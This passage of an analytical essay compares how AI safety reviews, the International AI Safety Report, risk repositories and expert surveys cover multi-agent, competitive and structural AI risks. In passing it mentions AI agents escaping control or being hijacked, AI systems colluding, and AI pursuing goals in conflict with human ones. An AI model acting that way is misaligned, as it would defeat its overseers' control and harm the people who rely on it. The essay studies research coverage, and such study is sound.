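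The United Nations panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the edition that deferred to it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and the management and governance of AI. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Governments can therefore still get an assessment of most of the missing topics, but readers of only the International AI Safety Report would see structural subjects shrink by half in a year, for a reason unrelated to the amount of research.

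### Human autonomy

The one new systemic heading covers how AI use affects people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The evidence is mainly about individuals. Relying on AI tools may weaken critical thinking, and people tend to trust a system's output without checking it (automation bias). Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of users show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people.

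The summary of the new section describes what happens to someone who relies on a chatbot, which could happen even if the person's employer and government needed them as much as ever. *Gradual Disempowerment*, co-written by Raymond Douglas of the 2026 writing group, makes a different argument that the heading might suggest, which is that institutions will stop depending on people and so stop serving them. The seven pages on human autonomy therefore only partly make up for the lost structural topics.

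### An objection from inside the panel

The interim report includes dissenting notes from one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, who represented Ireland. He found the report's tone too negative and feared it would leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He wanted future editions to assess how AI that generates text and images affects education, democratic processes and the circulation of information, and to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He also thought the lack of any discussion of human rights assessments before companies deploy a system was a significant omission.

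His second note resembles the critics' charge that alignment research looks for technical answers to social problems. The interim report was open to this criticism because its chapter on remedies deliberately excluded political, legal and social measures. Bengio called these measures equally important and didn't claim that technical ones would be enough.

Later editions partly addressed the objection. The remedies chapter was still titled "Technical approaches to risk management" in January 2025. In 2026 it became "Risk management", with 15 pages on practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, 12 on technical safeguards and eight on making society more resilient. The 2026 edition reported that 12 companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into law.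 This is governance work, so the edition gave governance more space among the remedies while giving social problems less space among the risks. However, the report named human rights as a subject for other assessments to cover.

### Competition between developers

In May 2024, Bengio described competition between AI companies as a "cross-cutting societal risk factor". He defined a risk factor as a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe. No edition of the report lists this competition as a risk itself.

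The argument is that a leading model costs a great deal to develop but little to supply to each additional customer, so the company with the best model can quickly take much of the market. Each company therefore has a strong incentive to build the most capable model, almost whatever it costs. A company that held its model back for extra testing could lose customers to one that didn't, so it is hard for any company to adopt strict safety standards alone. Governments may also offer lax rules to attract AI companies, as some have done with labour law.

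This scheme separates factors from risks, which is reasonable because a race does no harm by itself. If a hospital buys a model that its developer released early to beat a rival, and the model recommends a dangerous dose, the scheme counts the harm as a reliability problem and competition only as a factor that made it more likely. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to exactly this way of classifying harm, and their Uber case has the same form.

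In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report dropped the chapter's section on risk factors and moved competition to the chapter on remedies, under "Societal challenges for risk management and policymaking". That section is five pages long, compared with two for the societal factors in the interim report. According to its summary, companies and governments often face strong competitive pressure, which may lead them to give risk management lower priority. A government might do so when it thinks caution would make it fall behind other countries.

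In 2026 the corresponding section is "Technical and institutional challenges". The executive summary says that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, without mentioning rivalry between companies or countries. If rivalry is the cause, the rivals need an agreement each can trust the others to keep, but a government that blames speed alone might think it enough to hire more experts and write rules faster. The earlier wording is more useful to someone concerned about structural risk because it explains why no single company slows down.

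### AI systems that interact

None of the three editions has a heading for interactions between AI systems. The interim report comes closest, with a few sentences on finance in its discussion of market concentration. If several banks rely on the same model, they may all make similar decisions at once and destabilise a market. Similar failures might occur in defence or cybersecurity.

Suppose ten banks each use a model with a 1% chance each day of wrongly deciding to sell all the bank's government bonds. If the ten models are different and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks sell on the same day is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. If every bank uses the same model and feeds it the same data, the chance is about 1%. This danger differs from the conflict and collusion that Hammond and colleagues described, because the systems don't have to compete, communicate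 or detect one another. The 2026 report no longer has a heading for market concentration, so the example has no obvious place in it.

Bengio's 2024 discussion of AI agents was about one agent at a time. He worried that an agent acts with less human oversight, which raises the danger of accidents and misuse. The evidence came from tests in which a single agent tried to solve problems or write software, and agents were still unreliable at long tasks.

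In January 2025, the executive summary added "the potential for AI-to-AI interactions to create complex new risks" as one clause in a list of possible challenges from agents. The others are that users may not know what their own agents are doing, that agents may escape everyone's control and that attackers may hijack them. Bengio also said that methods for managing risks from agents were only beginning to appear.

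The 2026 summary gives a different reason for concern, that people have less chance to intervene before an autonomous agent's mistake causes harm. It doesn't mention interactions between agents. A summary of a 220-page report leaves out a lot, so the omission doesn't show that the writers ignored the subject, but they evidently didn't consider it a main point for ministers.

The 2026 edition could draw on better evidence. The January 2025 edition considered only work published before 5 December 2024, which was too early to include *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, but the next edition's cutoff was December 2025. Conitzer was a senior adviser for the 2026 edition, and Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Allan Dafoe were among its informal reviewers, so a lack of contact with specialists can't explain why the subject had no heading.

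The scope of the series is a better explanation. It covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and the first two editions exclude systems built for one task, except as supporting evidence. The clearest real cases of AI systems interacting badly involve single-task programs, such as the trading programs in the flash crash of 2010 and software that sets prices for rival shops. Agents based on general-purpose models were still new in 2024 and had little track record.

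The yearly schedule was another difficulty, which the team tried to address with shorter updates in October and November 2025. Transformer quotes the authors as explaining that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". Even so, the February 2026 edition could not use any evidence from 2026.

### The contrast with the shallow reviews

The two series appear to disagree sharply because their percentages measure different things. In the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, a government briefing, 45% of the pages on risk covered systemic risks, meaning harm to society. Leech's team excluded governance from the 2025 shallow review, a technical index, and classed 7.5% of its outputs as multi-agent research, which covers work on several AI systems or on whose values an AI should follow.

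The systemic sections draw on research in economics, energy analysis and science policy, nearly all of which the search terms for the 2025 shallow review would have missed. On labour markets, the interim report cites an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. It also cites a study that found freelance writers and editors had less work and earned less after ChatGPT came out, and a survey of 5,334 workers in seven countries, in which about 80% of those who used AI said it had improved their performance. The section on the research divide uses figures on where new PhDs find jobs, and the one on the environment includes estimates of how much electricity it takes to train a model.

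A section can therefore be long even if there is no technical safety research on its subject, and it can shrink, as the environment section did, even if no one is doing less work on that subject. The series does show that governments and their advisers regarded social effects as part of AI safety from the beginning. The technical reviews mostly treated them as a subject for another field.

Unlike governance, multipolar work had a main section in the shallow review of December 2025 but no heading in the International AI Safety Report two months later. There was more reason to include governance in the report than in a technical index, but no more reason to include research on how AI agents bargain.

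The critics' main fear also gets little space in the pages on jobs, where one would most expect it. In the interim report, Bengio considered an economy in which AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people, and wrote that this could cause wages to collapse across many sectors. He cited two works on this scenario, noted that economists had studied it very little, and reported that most of them considered such extreme scenarios "relatively fringe".

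## Independent counts of the same research, 2024 to 2026

The annual reviews' compilers mostly used their own judgement about what to list and how to classify it. Since 2024, other researchers have used written procedures to sort company papers, lists of risks and government documents, and have surveyed specialists about which subjects matter most. Their work covers some of the same material as the annual reviews under different rules, though they didn't set out to check those reviews.

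### Safety papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or lend themselves to large-scale misuse. They found the papers by reading through the companies' websites and searching a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

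They drew up eleven categories from earlier research agendas, including Critch and Krueger's, and from conversations with experts. They then read each paper's title and abstract, chose the one category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
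| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous skills from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (building misaligned models to study them) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The count of zero for multi-agent safety depends on what counts as safety. Delaney and colleagues knew of company papers on how AI agents interact in general, particularly from DeepMind, but found none specifically about making those interactions safe. They would probably also have excluded the DeepMind paper on training teams of agents that Larks mentioned in 2017.

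Eighty papers is also a small number. If multi-agent research made up 2.9% of the companies' safety work, the share of the two strictly multi-agent agendas in the 2025 shallow review, the chance of finding none in 80 randomly chosen papers would be $(1-0.029)^{80}$, or about 10%. At 7.5%, the share of that review's whole multi-agent section, the chance would be only 0.2%. The 80 papers weren't a random sample, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that finding none is consistent with a small amount of multi-agent work and hard to reconcile with a share of 7.5%.

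Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered companies' incentives to do each kind of research. Safety work can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback for safety, then found that it made chatbots more helpful. It also makes chatbots less likely to insult customers. The largest category in the table fits Critch's prediction that industry would pay for research on human preferences anyway.

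Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, safety by design or model organisms, and didn't expect the companies' incentives to work on them to grow much. They concluded that progress in these areas might be slow unless governments, charities or academics paid for it. Companies may have little incentive to work on multi-agent safety because a company gets all the benefit of a more helpful chatbot but shares the benefit of a safer market with its rivals.

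They didn't make the same forecast for research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, although it also had no papers. Google DeepMind had endorsed that approach by the following spring, so a company's priorities can change quickly. The count ends in July 2024, when agents based on general-purpose models were still new. A company whose agents have to negotiate with other companies' agents probably has a more direct reason to study how they behave together. The 2025 shallow review lists DeepMind as a funder of four of its six multi-agent agendas, which may reflect such a change or only a looser definition.

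Delaney and colleagues left out technical work that supports governance, as well as research on making the surroundings of AI systems safer. Their count therefore gives no evidence about governance or structural research. They corrected it in September 2024 because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers.

### Multi-agent and structural risks in 74 frameworks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland, counts risks instead of papers. The team collected documents that propose a general classification of the risks from AI. They searched databases, followed up citations and asked experts what they had missed. Of the 17,288 records they found, 43 met their criteria. They have since added more, and the March 2026 version covers 74 documents containing 1,725 risks.

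One reviewer assigned each risk to the most relevant of 24 subdomains. The table shows the subdomains closest to multi-agent, governance and structural work, with three others for comparison.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
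| Power centralisation and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

Multi-agent risks appear in five documents, and only AI welfare appears in fewer. Structural subjects are much more common. More than three-quarters of the documents include at least one social, economic or environmental harm, but they list results, such as lost jobs, more often than causes, such as a race between developers. The International AI Safety Report has the same emphasis. Slattery and colleagues coded its first two editions and recorded neither competitive dynamics nor multi-agent risks.

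Three times as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention multi-agent risks, but the database has about three times as many separate multi-agent risks as competitive ones. Specialised reports probably explain the difference. Hammond and colleagues wrote a long report solely on interacting systems, which counts as one document in the first column but contributes many risks to the second.

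Multi-agent risks were also a late addition. The classification had 23 subdomains in the December update (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2024) and 24 a year later (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The new subdomain is almost certainly multi-agent risks, added in April 2025. None of the 56 documents collected before then has a risk coded under that heading, but three of the nine added that month do. One is the report by Hammond and colleagues, whose distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion became the basis of the repository's description of multi-agent risks.

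Earlier frameworks may have described such risks in other words. The first document in the repository is by Critch, who had been writing about multi-agent failure for years when he published it in 2023. The coders put its risks under competitive dynamics, governance failure, weapons and cyberattacks, and unreliable systems. Another coder might have put at least one of them under multi-agent risks, which would raise the count from five documents to six.

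Slattery and colleagues also had to add competition to their classification of risks. They started from an existing classification of harms from language models and changed it whenever a risk didn't fit. Races between developers and failures of governance were among the most common risks missing from the original.

They also classified every risk by whether someone had caused it on purpose. For most subjects, the risks fell mainly into one category. The coders judged 82% of the risks about fraud and scams to be intentional, and 88% of those about unequal performance across groups to be unintentional. Risks about competitive dynamics split almost evenly, with 40% intentional and 45% unintentional. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk explains this split, because in a race each company deliberately releases its product early but none of them wants the resulting accident.

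Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the repository's risks the same way. They excluded documents in languages other than English and, in principle, documents about a single category of risk, such as a paper only about arms races. More importantly, a framework lists the dangers its writers thought of, which may include risks that nobody is studying.

### Laws and policies

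Researchers have since used the same classification to sort government documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) worked with the think tank CSET on a pilot covering more than 950 documents from CSET's collection of laws, policies and proposals. The MIT AI Risk Repository announced an expansion to more than 1,000 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A language model rated how well each document covered each of the 24 subdomains.

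Multi-agent risks were among the three least covered subjects in the pilot, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's analysis of the larger collection, they were still among the five least covered, along with power centralisation and environmental harm. Governance failure was among the five most covered.

The result for governance failure is doubtful because the researchers found that the language model overrated the coverage of documents that contained governance-related language, as nearly all laws do. That error is unlikely to explain a low rating for multi-agent risks. But the collection consists mainly of American documents, most of them federal, so it provides little evidence about policy in Europe or China.

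Power centralisation appears in 41% of the risk frameworks but ranks near the bottom in this collection of documents about AI. People who list risks may worry about it more than people who write rules do. Or governments may deal with it through competition law and constitutions, which the collection wouldn't include.

In *New Report*, which announced the work by Hammond and colleagues, the Cooperative AI Foundation claimed that most research and policy discussion is about single agents or less advanced AI. The foundation funds multi-agent research, so it has an interest in saying so, but the mapping supports the claim for American policy.

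### Which research specialists thought promising

Having little research on a subject is more worrying if experts on it think it should be a priority. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked specialists about this in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). It invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

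Respondents chose the fields they knew from a list covering 105 areas. On a scale of one to five, they rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage;
- another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to get scores for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two to get a score for promise. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, which left 76. All the areas in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, and three ranked in the top eleven.

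| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |

These ranks are based on ratings from six or seven people. If one of the seven who rated the importance of multi-agent security had given it a three instead of a five, its score would have fallen to 17.14 and its rank from eighth to fourteenth.

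The seven were probably also enthusiastic about their field, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and then let them rate their own fields. But they did this for every area, and not all the ratings were high. Areas of machine learning theory, such as the study of how optimisation algorithms behave, came near the bottom.

The survey's ranking doesn't match the amount of work other researchers found. Six of the ten areas rated most promising were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and evaluation already accounted for 11% of the company papers and 22% of the outputs in the 2025 shallow review. Multi-agent research did about as well in the survey, but it accounted for none of the company papers and, on the strict definition, under 3% of the review's outputs. Iterated amplification scored less than 13 for promise,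 although Delaney and colleagues counted it under human feedback, the companies' largest category.

The mismatch is some of the best evidence that multi-agent research deserved more effort than it received. The evidence is still weak, because few people rated the areas and the two measurements are related. The first $10 million usually achieves more in a field with few researchers than in a crowded one, so multi-agent research may have scored well on tractability partly because there was so little of it.

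O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and social factors by design, so the survey can't show whether specialists would have ranked them higher still.

### How severe experts thought structural risks were

A larger survey did cover those subjects, but its questions were about dangers, not research. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the repository's 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own.

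The experts first imagined that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest severity rating, at 3.49 on a scale of one to five. Power centralisation was also in the top five. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

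A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar than extinction. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, and all 24 above 5% even if society took practical steps to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, so the order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

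With practical steps in place, five risks stayed above 10%. They included power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, but not competitive dynamics. The experts apparently thought that practical steps could reduce the risk from competition between developers more than the risk from centralised power.

The experts' ratings suggest that some structural risks get less attention than they deserve. Only 21% of the risk frameworks mention competition between developers, but the experts rated it as severe as any other danger on the list. Their ratings contrast even more with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out a few months later and had dropped its headings for market concentration and the environment. But a person can consider a risk severe without believing that more research would help. For example, someone who thinks only a treaty can stop an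 AI race might want diplomats to work on it instead of computer scientists.

### What these studies add to the annual reviews

The studies' figures for multi-agent work broadly match the reviews' shares, which ranged from about 3% to 8%. The repository's figure of 7% of documents falls in that range partly by chance, because it counts documents that mention a risk rather than papers that study it.

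These sources agree, but they are not fully independent of each other. IAPS published both the company count and the survey of research priorities. Saeri and Slattery worked on the repository. The mapping of government documents and the Delphi survey both use its classification, so if it defines multi-agent risk too narrowly, all three will have the same fault.

The three possible reasons for a low count apply differently to each study that counted papers or documents. The table is about multi-agent work.

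| Study | Out of scope? | Under another heading? | Little work of this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues on company papers | No, it had its own category | Possibly, since each paper got one category | Likely for published safety papers from three companies up to July 2024 |
| Slattery and colleagues on risk frameworks | No, it has had its own subdomain since 2025 | Possibly, since each risk got one subdomain | Unknown, since a list of risks isn't research |
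| The mapping of government documents | No, the model rated it for every document | Unlikely, since a document could score on several subjects | Likely for American policy, unknown for research |

Scope therefore can't be the explanation in any of the three cases. The company count is the most useful for judging the charge of neglect, because it counts actual research and its makers were looking for work on multi-agent safety. Papers they filed under other categories could raise the figure above zero, but it would take eight of them to reach 10%.

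None of these studies counts governance research. Delaney and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues excluded it, and the repository counts failures of governance, not papers about how to prevent them. The studies therefore can't confirm the rise in governance research in Larks's later reviews, to about a fifth of the pieces. They also don't count people, so they can't confirm the shallow reviews' estimates of staff or show the ratio of governance researchers to technical researchers.
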